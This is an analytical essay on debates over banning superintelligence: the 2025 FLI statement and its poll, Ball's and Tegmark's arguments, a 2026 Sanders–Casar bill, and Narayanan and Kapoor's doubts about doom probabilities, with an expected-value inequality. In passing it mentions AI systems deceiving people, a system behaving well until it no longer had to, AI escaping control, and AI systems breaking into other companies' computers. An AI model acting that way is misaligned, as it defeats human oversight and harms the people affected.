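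The signatories had little else in common. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, evangelical leaders, and Mike Mullen, formerly America's most senior military officer. The right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice both signed.

### The poll behind "95 percent"

The institute released a poll alongside the statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the answers of 2,000 American adults. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that many researchers thought such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that proponents promised enormous benefits, and that critics warned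 of extreme risks.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent of respondents thought superhuman AI should be developed either never or only after someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. That figure includes the 30 percent who said never. Another 16 percent wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, though only 5 percent chose the latter. The pollsters classed the answers of a further 16 percent as ambiguous.

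Tegmark told the press that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That number includes everyone except the 5 percent, even people who would leave the matter to ordinary business and people who weren't sure. The claim is defensible as a statement about a race, but Tegmark later used it in a debate to argue for the prohibition, and 64 percent is the better figure for that purpose. Even this figure doesn't exactly match support for the statement calling for the prohibition, because some of the 64 percent would never lift the prohibition, and a respondent could be in that group without wanting public buy-in as a second condition.

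The same poll gives a reason not to read too much into agreement with statements that sound reasonable. Majorities rated every listed benefit of superhuman AI as a good reason to develop it and every listed risk as a good reason not to. For instance, 67 percent thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, and 66 percent thought possible extinction was a good reason not to.

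### The pause letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute had made a much more concrete request in March 2023. Its open letter, reproduced in Stein-Perlman's *FLI open letter* (2023), called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On 31 March, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that this did not mean halting all AI research or withdrawing products already on the market. More than 30,000 people had signed by the time the six months ran out, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

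The pause letter named a model, a period and the people who should act, so anyone could check whether a lab had complied. The 2025 statement names none of these. It would stop only a kind of system that nobody had yet built, so it asks for less than the pause letter in the short run. But it has no end date and sets no procedure for deciding when scientists or the public have met its two conditions, so it may ask for far more in the long run.

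Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who declined to sign the 2023 letter but signed the 2025 statement, reads the statement in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* as forbidding only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He says its loudest critics think superintelligence is at least several years away, so on their view a reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development until then. This is a fair answer to those critics, but it is much less reassuring from a signatory who thinks superintelligence could arrive soon, because the prohibition would then affect real projects soon too. One reader of his post asked whether any technology, "from fire to the printing press" to mobile phones, had ever met the two conditions before people used it.

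### Ball's objection

The best-known critic was Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that there was at least an 80 percent chance of something he would call superintelligence within 20 years. But he objected that any version of the policy specific enough to carry out "would not feel nice to sign".

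Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes his original post, and he developed the argument in a debate with Tegmark that Liron Shapira hosted, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. A prohibition has to become law, and the law has to define superintelligence. Any definition is likely to cover systems people would want, such as one that solves the open problems of mathematics.
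2. Governments may lift the prohibition only when scientists agree that someone can build superintelligence safely.
3. Scientists can't find this out by theory alone. Somebody has to build the system, or large parts of it, and study it in a constrained setting.
4. Nobody else may do so, which means that governments must set up an approved institution to do the work.
5. A group of governments, which already have armies and police, would then have sole control of the most powerful technology ever made.

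Ball called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". He also doubted that governments would ever cooperate well enough to set it up.

Tegmark answered the third step by saying that a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building a nuclear reactor. But engineers can make that calculation because they understand reactors. Ball pointed out that aviation regulators ask for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as what the turbines are made of, rather than proof that it won't crash. He couldn't see what the equivalent would be for a system that can do almost anything. Ball's argument is stronger, at least until somebody produces a theory of neural networks as good as the physics of reactors.

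The fourth step is less secure. Tegmark noted that laboratories studying dangerous viruses need special facilities and advance approval. Those requirements haven't concentrated the research in one world laboratory. But Tegmark also thinks that even one mistake with superintelligence would be too many. If he's right, ten licensed laboratories would mean ten chances of disaster, and a single guarded institution starts to look sensible. The more dangerous someone thinks superintelligence is, the harder it is to avoid Ball's conclusion, unless they want nobody to build it.

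Ball's objection resembles a motte-and-bailey charge about policy. The motte is that nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe, which few people would oppose. The bailey is a global authority strong enough to enforce this. Campaigners can count people who sign on to the first as supporters of the second. Ball doesn't use the term in the debate, and neither Mowshowitz nor Marketing AI Institute reports him using it elsewhere.

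Ball's argument would fail as an accusation of that kind, because the statement doesn't propose a global authority and Ball added that part himself. It is more serious as an argument about consequences, because people who call for a prohibition have committed themselves to some means of enforcing it. People who signed the 2023 extinction statement had made no such commitment, since they asked only that reducing the risk of extinction be a priority.

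### The replies

Scott Alexander replied that a vague statement of shared values can come before a plan. The statement is meant to create common knowledge, where people know that many others care and know that those others know it too. They can then work out what to do. He also questioned Ball's guess about what enforcement would look like, and asked why even that kind of enforcement would be worse than doing nothing.

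Ball accepted a comparison with the abolition of slavery, and wrote that he would have kept quiet if the statement had said only "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the part about waiting for proof of safety, because he didn't see how research could continue under that condition. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he had supposed that the drafters added that part as a compromise to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz thought so too, and suspected that Ball would not have kept quiet about the shorter statement.

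Ball's remark makes some sense given his argument. A permanent ban needs no approved builder, so nobody would end up with a monopoly on superintelligence, although someone would still have to police the ban around the world. The condition for lifting a temporary ban looks like a concession, but it creates the monopoly. Making the ban permanent doesn't help with the first step of his argument, however, since a permanent ban needs a definition as much as a temporary one does, and in the debate Ball called the vagueness of the terms his "fundamental issue". Mowshowitz's suspicion therefore has some basis.

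In the debate, Ball also in effect answered Alexander's question about doing nothing. He most feared a tyranny in which a small group controlled AI and a large underclass had little power over their own lives, and he thought many kinds of licensing would make this more likely. He put the chance of AI seizing control and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent, though he later said he had made the figure up on the spot, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence at over 90 percent if governments did nothing. The gap between these estimates probably helps explain why Ball, unlike Tegmark, feared the enforcers more than AI.

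Mowshowitz objected that Ball offered only two choices, building superintelligence as soon as possible or handing unchecked power to a global body. He thought people could reject the first without endorsing the second. Another respondent noted that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. Kokotajlo called the statement "basically common sense" and said it was obviously not a detailed policy proposal. That's true, but calling for a "prohibition" goes further than common sense requires. Supporters can fairly say that the details come later, as long as they don't later cite the signatures as support for those details.

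It is unclear whether the signatories would have refused to sign a version that spelled out enforcement, but at least one might accept a scheme he dislikes. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and signed the statement, granted that turning it into good policy would not be easy. He disliked the idea of an AI regulator modelled on America's Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, but said that if nothing better were available he "might hold my nose and go for it". Such a regulator would be much milder than the enforcement scheme Ball described.

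Ball predicted that many others had vaguer worries than Tegmark's, and Tegmark agreed that their reasons varied. Mullen saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Bannon feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders were concerned about human dignity. A superintelligence that always obeyed its owners might satisfy Mullen, but it could still put the workers Bannon worried about out of a job.

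### The child labour comparison

Tegmark answered the complaint about vagueness by saying that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". In the debate he made the same point about laws against child pornography. He said the statement's vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature", because broad agreement creates the political will for experts to draft something.

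This does show that a demand needn't come with a definition. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and appointed a handful of inspectors to check compliance. A campaigner who wanted a limit of 12 might have been disappointed, but she would have recognised the law as a version of what she asked for.

Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Mowshowitz accepted this but doubted that it mattered, since the principle is the same. The difference matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to sign. A country can protect its own children whatever its neighbours do, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as Tegmark thinks, a ban on it fails as soon as one country breaks it. Enforcement would have to cover every country with enough computing power, including those that never agreed to the ban. It would also be harder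 to find out whether the ban should end. Nobody has to employ children to judge whether a ban on child labour is still needed, but Ball argues that somebody would have to build much of a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe.

Ball also said that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence. Unlike child labour, superintelligence has no existing example that campaigners can point to. Ball expects that by about 2030 there will be a system that is better than any human at coding and legal reasoning and can make major advances in science, without the dangers Tegmark fears. Two people could sign the same statement and discover, when such a system appeared, that only one had meant to prohibit it. Tegmark is entitled to campaign without a draft law, but he can't assume that his signatories will support the draft once it is written.

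### From a ban to a licence

The debate produced something closer to a motte-and-bailey. When Shapira asked how a law could define superintelligence, Tegmark said it didn't need to. He would treat AI companies like drug companies, which must persuade independent experts that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. If a company couldn't show that its system wouldn't cause the overthrow of the US government, the regulator would reject the system. Ball immediately pointed out that "instead of saying we should ban superintelligence", Tegmark was now proposing a licensing regime. In his closing remarks, Ball added that Tegmark had not spent much time defending the actual statement.

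Tegmark could say that licensing would have the same effect as the prohibition, because nobody would get a licence if nobody could show how to control a superintelligence. That works if companies need the licence before they build. But a drug company may develop and test a medicine before the FDA approves it for sale. A similar rule for AI would let a company build superintelligence in its own laboratory, which the statement would prohibit, and people might lose control of it there. Licensing also drops the statement's second condition, public buy-in, because experts would decide without it.

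Tegmark satisfies most of the four-part test. He had published the call for a prohibition before Ball challenged it. He answered a challenge to the ban by defending licensing, which was easier to accept, and later went back to saying that nobody should be allowed to build superintelligence before people can control it. It is unclear, though, whether defending licensing was a retreat. His examples don't settle the question, because restaurants and medicines need approval before they reach customers, while reactors need it before construction starts. He was explaining how a prohibition would work if he had reactors in mind, but defending a milder policy in its place if he had medicines in mind. Nobody asked him which he meant, so the charge is unproved.

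Ball said he would have been open to a call from the institute for investigation, or for guarantees from companies about tests of their models. He said neither would have provoked the "visceral negative reaction" he had to the ban.

### The 2023 letter as a club

Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint. He thought the 2023 pause letter was deeply flawed, but was at first glad that somebody had written it. He now considers that a mistake. For years, he says, people have used the letter "as a club with which to browbeat or mock" anyone who suggests that advanced AI might endanger us, by claiming that such a person must have wanted the pause in 2023 or must want one now. He says this is usually untrue.

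These critics treat a weak man as typical of everyone who worries about AI. Ridiculing the pause does not answer people like Altman, who signed the extinction statement after criticising the pause letter. Critics may hold the institute to both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, since it wrote both, but they may not hold people who signed only one to the other.

Mowshowitz doesn't name anyone who used the 2023 letter this way, but he does name someone who did something similar in 2025. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the new statement a "Stop AI" letter. The statement would prohibit only superintelligence, and its introduction begins with the claim that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". Krishnan could have argued, as Ball did, that a ban on superintelligence would in practice stop much else. Without that argument,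 the label attributes to the signatories a demand they hadn't made.

### A prohibition spelled out

The statement had 32,214 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it, over 50,000 by November 2025 according to the AI Safety Newsletter, and 71,390 by July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a coalition of more than 40 organisations repeated the demand in a Pro-Human AI Declaration.

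On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that allows a partial test of Ball's prediction. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a cabinet-level agency to monitor advanced AI systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to stop anyone building superintelligence elsewhere.

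Little here supports Ball's fear of a government monopoly. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the ban as permanent, and neither document provides for an approved builder. Such a ban is closer to the "never" that Ball said he could have let pass than to the conditional ban he attacked.

His worry about definitions looks much stronger. The institute's statement concerns AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The bill's summary covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. That threshold is far lower and might cover products already on sale. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model its president said could be powerful enough to count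 as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Sanders used a narrower description in public. In a post that Axios quotes, he defined superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", able to operate beyond our control. Someone could agree to ban that without agreeing to ban everything that matches human performance. If Sanders defended the bill using only this narrower definition, he would be making the motte-and-bailey move with a definition, as other speakers do with a prediction, but one post and one summary don't establish that he has.

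The bill also pauses all advanced AI development until the new agency has rules in place, a step the 2025 statement didn't request. The statement's signatories therefore haven't endorsed the bill, and the announcement doesn't claim they have. It supports the bill by citing recent incidents in which AI systems broke into other companies' computers, and AI companies' own promises to stop if they couldn't operate safely.

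The president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, responded that "banning advances in artificial intelligence would be a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). That would have been an exaggeration as a response to the 2025 statement, but it is mostly fair when applied to a bill with this definition and a general pause.

When Forkast covered the proposal in early September, it had no bill number or committee. That same week, all G20 members, including the United States, endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators specifically for AI.

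## Uncertain probabilities and the case for drastic policy

A ban on superintelligence would have immediate drawbacks, and the disaster it is meant to prevent may never come, so a government considering one would want to know how likely the disaster is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think nobody can reliably estimate this. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that existing forecasts are guesses and that governments shouldn't restrict AI development because of them.

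### Three ways to justify a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that makes a law because of a forecast has to explain the forecast to the people it restricts. People can ignore a tipster's odds on the Kentucky Derby, but they can't ignore a law. If a government stopped companies from releasing AI models openly, for instance, it would have to justify this to everyone who benefits from those models. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to do so.

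One way to estimate a probability is to count similar events. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but nothing resembles extinction by AI closely enough for this to work. Forecasters have tried comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

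A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. Astronomers can work out how often large asteroids hit from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. They can then use physics to calculate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin farming around the world. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

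That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, who train in methods of prediction, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. Even among the AI experts, a quarter said 12 percent or more and a quarter said 0.25 percent or less.

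Track records don't show which forecasters to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second would overrate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that she was worse, because her error affects few forecasts and changes their scores only slightly.

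Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who become AI researchers tend to already believe that AI can change the world, and people who worry about extinction may be drawn to forecasting. The same scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the top of her range. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather drop the numbers. They strongly disagree with the 2023 extinction statement, but they call it "admirably blunt" because it gives none.

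### From "unknowable" to "very low"

A short forum reply accused the essay of treating our inability to know the probability of doom as evidence that it is very low. This is a motte-and-bailey charge against sceptics, much like the one Daniel invited when he called extinction science fiction and then retreated to saying nobody had proved it would happen. The reply also complained that the essay covers only the biases that push estimates up, and that it dismisses the possibility of arguing about the danger directly.

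The complaint about biases is partly wrong. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters might also underestimate the risk. They find the reasons for thinking so less persuasive and leave them out because "the burden of evidence is thus asymmetric". In their view, only people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their numbers. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who must argue first, but it isn't evidence about the size of the danger.

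The text contains evidence both for and against the main charge. Narayanan and Kapoor never give a probability of their own. They write that even the superforecasters' low figures may be "vast overestimates", but that "we just can't know for sure". They also say that governments should do something about the risk.

Other passages suggest they do have a low figure in mind. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15 percent, the authors remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label. They also describe the typical view in the AI safety community as "rather alarmist". This fits the rest of the essay if they mean that the alarm exceeds the evidence. But if they mean that it exceeds the danger, they are claiming to know how large the danger is.

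Their opening comparison has the same problem. They ask whether readers would take an 80 percent forecast of an alien landing seriously if it came without evidence. Readers wouldn't, mainly because they already think a landing very unlikely, but people disagree about whether AI deserves the same initial skepticism. One reader of the essay replied with a different example, in which a reliable but vague message tells us that aliens will arrive in 20 years. We would have no similar events to count and no theory of how aliens behave, but it would still be foolish not to prepare.

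The essay is weakest on policy. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". The forum respondent asked why they hadn't written "even if the risk is high". Checking policies only against the bottom of the range will favour those that suit a low risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk". Someone can know that a policy raises a risk without knowing how large the risk was, but the claim needs an argument, which they defer to a later essay.

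The reply does not prove its accusation of motte-and-bailey, because the paper it criticizes never claims that the risk is very low and so has no such claim to return to. But the reply does identify a real difference between "these forecasts can't justify a restriction" and "a restriction is unnecessary".

### What they argued later

Narayanan and Kapoor tried to fill that gap in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It treats catastrophe from an AI with the wrong aims as a "speculative" risk, which they define as one where the true risk may be zero and further research could tell us. A speculative risk in this sense isn't necessarily small. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and later measurements settled whether it would.

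They also give reasons for thinking the risk is small that don't depend on how little anyone knows about it. They argue that an AI system has to prove reliable on lesser decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. A robot that took "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible" too literally might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down long before it controlled a factory. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix. A critic can dispute all of this, and the obvious objection is MIRI's, that a capable system could behave well until it no longer had to.

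They also adopted a fairer rule for policy. Governments should prefer measures that remain helpful, "or at least not harmful", if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Early warning systems, research funding and protection for whistleblowers easily meet this standard. Encouraging open releases of AI models fails it, because they accept that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend it, cautiously and for now, provided that governments are ready to change course. They openly acknowledge that they are betting on the future they think more likely, but this still favours the low end of the range.

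They oppose restriction mostly because of the effects they expect it to have. They argue that nonproliferation, their term for limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, would make many products depend on a few models, so that a single flaw could affect them all. They compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Nonproliferation would also give fewer outside researchers the access they need to find faults.

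*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, no longer relies much on the probability of extinction. It discusses criminals who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and agrees that the danger is real. It sets a higher bar for measures that address harms that haven't happened yet, restrict companies for what other people might do, or bypass the normal process of making laws. It accepts that limiting access to advanced systems might help for a while. But it argues that openly available models are only months behind the best ones, so the delay would be short, and governments should use it to strengthen the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids.

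The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, disputes much of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the idea that people can stay safe by controlling systems whose aims are wrong. Yet *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) lists several measures both sides support, including independent audits, transparency rules for developers, and preventing AI from improving itself unmonitored. People with very different expectations of doom could support all of these.

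### When a small risk is enough

Advocates of strong action sometimes answer doubts about doom by saying that even a small chance of human extinction justifies a great effort to prevent it. This can be a retreat from the claim that doom is likely, but it can also be correct, depending on the policy they want.

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes the measure, and *r* the share of that probability that the measure removes. Let *q* be the added risk that the measure itself causes a comparable catastrophe, *C* its other costs, and *L* the loss from a catastrophe, in the same units as *C*. Without the measure, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, the expected loss is *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* from the original danger, plus *q* × *L* from the new one, plus *C*. Taking the measure is better than doing nothing when

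*p* × *r* > *q* + *C*/*L*

Suppose *p* is 2 percent and a programme of research and testing would remove a tenth of the danger without adding any (*r* = 10 percent, *q* = 0). The left side is then 0.2 percent, so the programme is worth up to 0.2 percent of *L*. If *L* is the value of eight billion lives, that is the value of saving 16 million of them. Someone who holds only the modest claim could therefore support a very large programme.

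Suppose instead that a worldwide ban would remove half the danger but add a 2 percent risk of a comparable catastrophe, perhaps through a war over enforcement. At *p* = 2 percent, the ban removes one percentage point of risk and adds two, so it would be a mistake even if it had no other downsides. At *p* = 90 percent, it removes 45 points and adds two, so it is worth adopting if its other downsides total less than 43 percent of *L*.

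These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. The table gives the highest cost, as a share of *L*, at which each measure would still be better than doing nothing.

| Measure | *p* = 2% | *p* = 25% | *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and testing (*r* = 10%, *q* = 0) | 0.2% | 2.5% | 9% |
| Worldwide ban (*r* = 50%, *q* = 2%) | Not worth it even if free | 10.5% | 43% |

With these numbers, a ban that cost nothing would break even at a *p* of 4 percent, and one that cost a tenth of *L* would break even at 24 percent. A 2 percent risk is therefore enough to justify the research programme but not the ban, and someone who cites it in support of the ban is relying on a higher probability that she hasn't defended. A critic who shows that doom is not 90 percent likely hasn't refuted the ban either, because even the costlier version would be worth having at any probability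 above 24 percent.

People who agree about *p* can still disagree about the ban. Ball's worry about who would enforce it belongs in *q*, and Richards's objection to calling extinction a "global priority" belongs in *C*, since attention to one danger takes attention away from others. A supporter who is sure that a ban could never cause a disaster can favour it even at *p* = 2 percent, provided that *C* is less than 1 percent of *L*. But her case then depends on enforcement, so she should expect to argue about it. She would also have to compare the ban with measures that have a lower *C* and might remove much of the same danger.

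### An optimist who wants more done

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog holds the combination of views that the research programme requires. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply by an alignment researcher, quotes him calling himself "a rosy optimist" by the standards of people who have studied the subject. He also called that level of risk insane, said the world should be doing "a lot more" to prevent a catastrophe, and urged readers to take jobs in alignment.

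He reached the figure by estimating the chances of five ways people might escape catastrophe. He gave a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. If somebody does, he thought there was a 70 percent chance that ordinary training would give them acceptable aims, and if it didn't, a 70 percent chance that better methods would. If both failed, he gave a 60 percent chance that the systems would do something alarming early enough for people to shut them down. If they didn't, he gave a 20 percent chance that they still couldn't overpower humanity. Catastrophe requires all five escapes to fail, which gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 percent.

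Bentham's Bulldog isn't using a motte-and-bailey. He gives a low probability, asks for the kind of effort that a low probability can justify, and rejects the advice to "just try to ban it". The illustrative figures above support that rejection, because at 2.6 percent a ban would remove 1.3 percentage points of risk and add two. His case for doing more also rests on a further 8 percent chance, by his estimate, of catastrophe from people misusing a superintelligence.

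The alignment researcher objects that this way of calculating tends to produce low answers. Yudkowsky calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. People give each stage a moderate probability, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and don't revise their views enough after imagining that an earlier stage has gone badly. For instance, if ordinary training and better methods had both failed, that would suggest the problem was harder than expected and the people working on it less competent, so later ways of avoiding disaster should look less likely too. The researcher shows that the same method can also make doom look likely. Someone who gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years is committed to a 63 percent chance of doom over the century, though each yearly figure sounds reassuring.

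Small changes in the stage probabilities make a large difference here, and a person could make them quickly without learning anything new about AI. If Bentham's Bulldog lowered his three middle figures from 70, 70 and 60 percent to 50 percent each, his total would rise from 2.6 to 9 percent. The ban would then remove 4.5 points of risk and add two points, so it would be worth having if its other downsides amounted to less than 2.5 percent of *L*.

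### Counting the remedy twice

The alignment researcher asked Bentham's Bulldog what the stages meant and learned that the 60 percent chance of a shutdown includes a worldwide ban after an alarming incident. The 10 percent chance that nobody builds superintelligence also includes a possible ban. So the 2.6 percent is low partly because Bentham's Bulldog expects people to act, and anyone who cites it to show that a ban is unnecessary is assuming that one may happen.

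The *p* in the inequality has to be the probability of catastrophe without the measure. If people would never shut the systems down, Bentham's Bulldog's other figures give a *p* of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 6.5 percent. At that probability, the illustrative ban would be better than never acting if its other costs were below about 1.2 percent of *L*. If the alternative is to wait for an alarming incident and ban superintelligence then, *p* stays at 2.6 percent and the illustrative ban is not worth having. He and a campaigner could therefore accept the same figures and still disagree about the ban because they were comparing it with different alternatives.

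A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the same point with asteroids. If we were certain of deflecting any large asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but we'd be wrong to conclude that we didn't need to deflect one. The reader argued that it is easy to say what would happen if nobody acted on an asteroid but much harder with AI, because a company that makes its product obey instructions is both reducing the danger and improving the product.

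Dario Amodei of Anthropic also objects to treating the risk as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects describing AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the risk depends on how carefully companies train, inspect and hold back their models. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for slower progress in AI so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. His reported estimate of 10 to 25 percent is hard to use for or against that proposal unless we know whether it assumes that companies slow down.

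### From "a huge deal" to one research project

Even when nobody exaggerates the danger, an argument can also go wrong in the step from danger to remedy. A commenter on an effective altruism forum illustrated this with an invented conversation in which Alice, who works on AI safety, tells Bob that AI will have a huge impact and that people need to deal with it now. Bob agrees, and says he is worried about racial discrimination and about armies using AI. Alice is pleased. When Bob asks what he can do, she tells him to work on learning from human feedback, which means training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, and he follows her advice.

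The commenter thought Alice had tricked Bob, whose reasons for caring about AI should have led him to campaign against its military use. To the commenter, this resembled a motte-and-bailey, with "AI will be a huge deal" as the motte and "you should be working on learning from human feedback" as the bailey. But it seemed more accurate to say that Alice had given Bob a reason to care about one problem and then told him how to work on a different one, without noticing the difference.

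In terms of the inequality, Alice established a large *p* for Bob's worries and then recommended better training, whose *r* for those worries is close to zero. Better training might make a weapon more obedient, but it wouldn't keep the weapon out of a war. Raising her estimate of the danger would barely help her case, because *p* is multiplied by an *r* close to zero.

The person the commenter was replying to agreed that anyone who cares about AI because of a specific problem should work on that problem, but still wanted to start with a general argument that AI matters and only then think hard about what will go wrong and how to prevent it. This approach is honest if the thinking happens. But a newcomer who hears the general argument from someone who already has a project to recommend may never do that thinking.

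### Very small probabilities

If extinction is an infinite loss, perhaps because it prevents every future life, then *C*/*L* is zero for any finite *C*. The inequality becomes *p* × *r* > *q*, and a government should accept any finite sacrifice for a one-in-a-trillion reduction in the risk. Like Richards and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager and reject it. They are right that it leads to absurd policies, but the calculation still doesn't favour every drastic measure. A comparable catastrophe caused by the measure would also be an infinite loss, so a ban with a *q* of 2 percent still fails when *p* is 2 percent.

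The objection is weaker against the ordinary estimates. Even at the median superforecaster's 0.38 percent, a programme that removed a tenth of the risk would save about three million lives on average, counting only people now alive. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, who put the risk at about one in 10,000, noted that nobody would want an essential part of a nuclear power station to have that chance of failing. The same reader pointed out that people such as Yudkowsky, who think doom very likely, do not need Pascal's reasoning.

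Narayanan and Kapoor fear that even a 1 percent estimate would push governments into "draconian measures such as stopping AI development". On the illustrative figures, an estimate of *p* = 1 percent would not justify a ban, because the ban would remove only half a percentage point of risk. The estimate would justify spending much more on safety, as they also say. Their fear makes sense as a prediction about politicians, who may react to "a 1 percent chance of extinction" without doing this calculation.

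### Invented numbers

A more serious objection is that every term in the inequality is a guess. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers estimating the risk from deaths AI has already caused. There are too few to show a trend, and even if there were enough, they would be evidence about present systems, not the future ones people fear. Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly in 2025 that a policy's effects are uncertain in direction as well as size. If nobody knows whether a ban would reduce the danger, a more careful estimate of *p* won't help decide whether to impose one.

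*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman 2024) defends the use of probabilities for unique events, including in policy. Hickman works for Metaculus, a forecasting site, and so has an interest in the answer. One argument for the practice is that numbers let others check who has been right about AI so far. That works for milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor also think are worth forecasting. But it doesn't address their example of the forecaster who never gives a probability below 1 percent, because a person can predict next year's models very well and still be wrong about the probability of extinction by a factor of a thousand.

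The inequality is more useful for finding a threshold than for producing an answer. The illustrative research programme is worth a good deal at both 5 and 15 percent, so nobody has to choose between them, while the case for the ban depends on its cost and on *q*. A government that rejects a ban is acting as if *p* × *r* were too small to justify it, even if it never puts numbers on either.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer, independently of the arithmetic, that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, even if acting on the belief would have the better expected result. They doubt that anyone could put a number on breaking this principle and add it to *C*. An advocate of a ban might reply that people who reasonably fear superintelligence never agreed to let companies build it. With or without a ban, some people have to live with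 a belief they reject, but only a ban uses the law to force them to.

Some proposals depend so little on the estimates that the dispute hardly affects them. The policy paper *Radical Optionality* assumes there is "a real possibility" that within ten years AI will change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and that its benefits and dangers are deeply uncertain. From this and two further assumptions, it argues for building the institutions that governments would need to manage such a technology, and a reader who puts the probability of extinction at nearly zero could still agree.

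### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports the plan's two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company must show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

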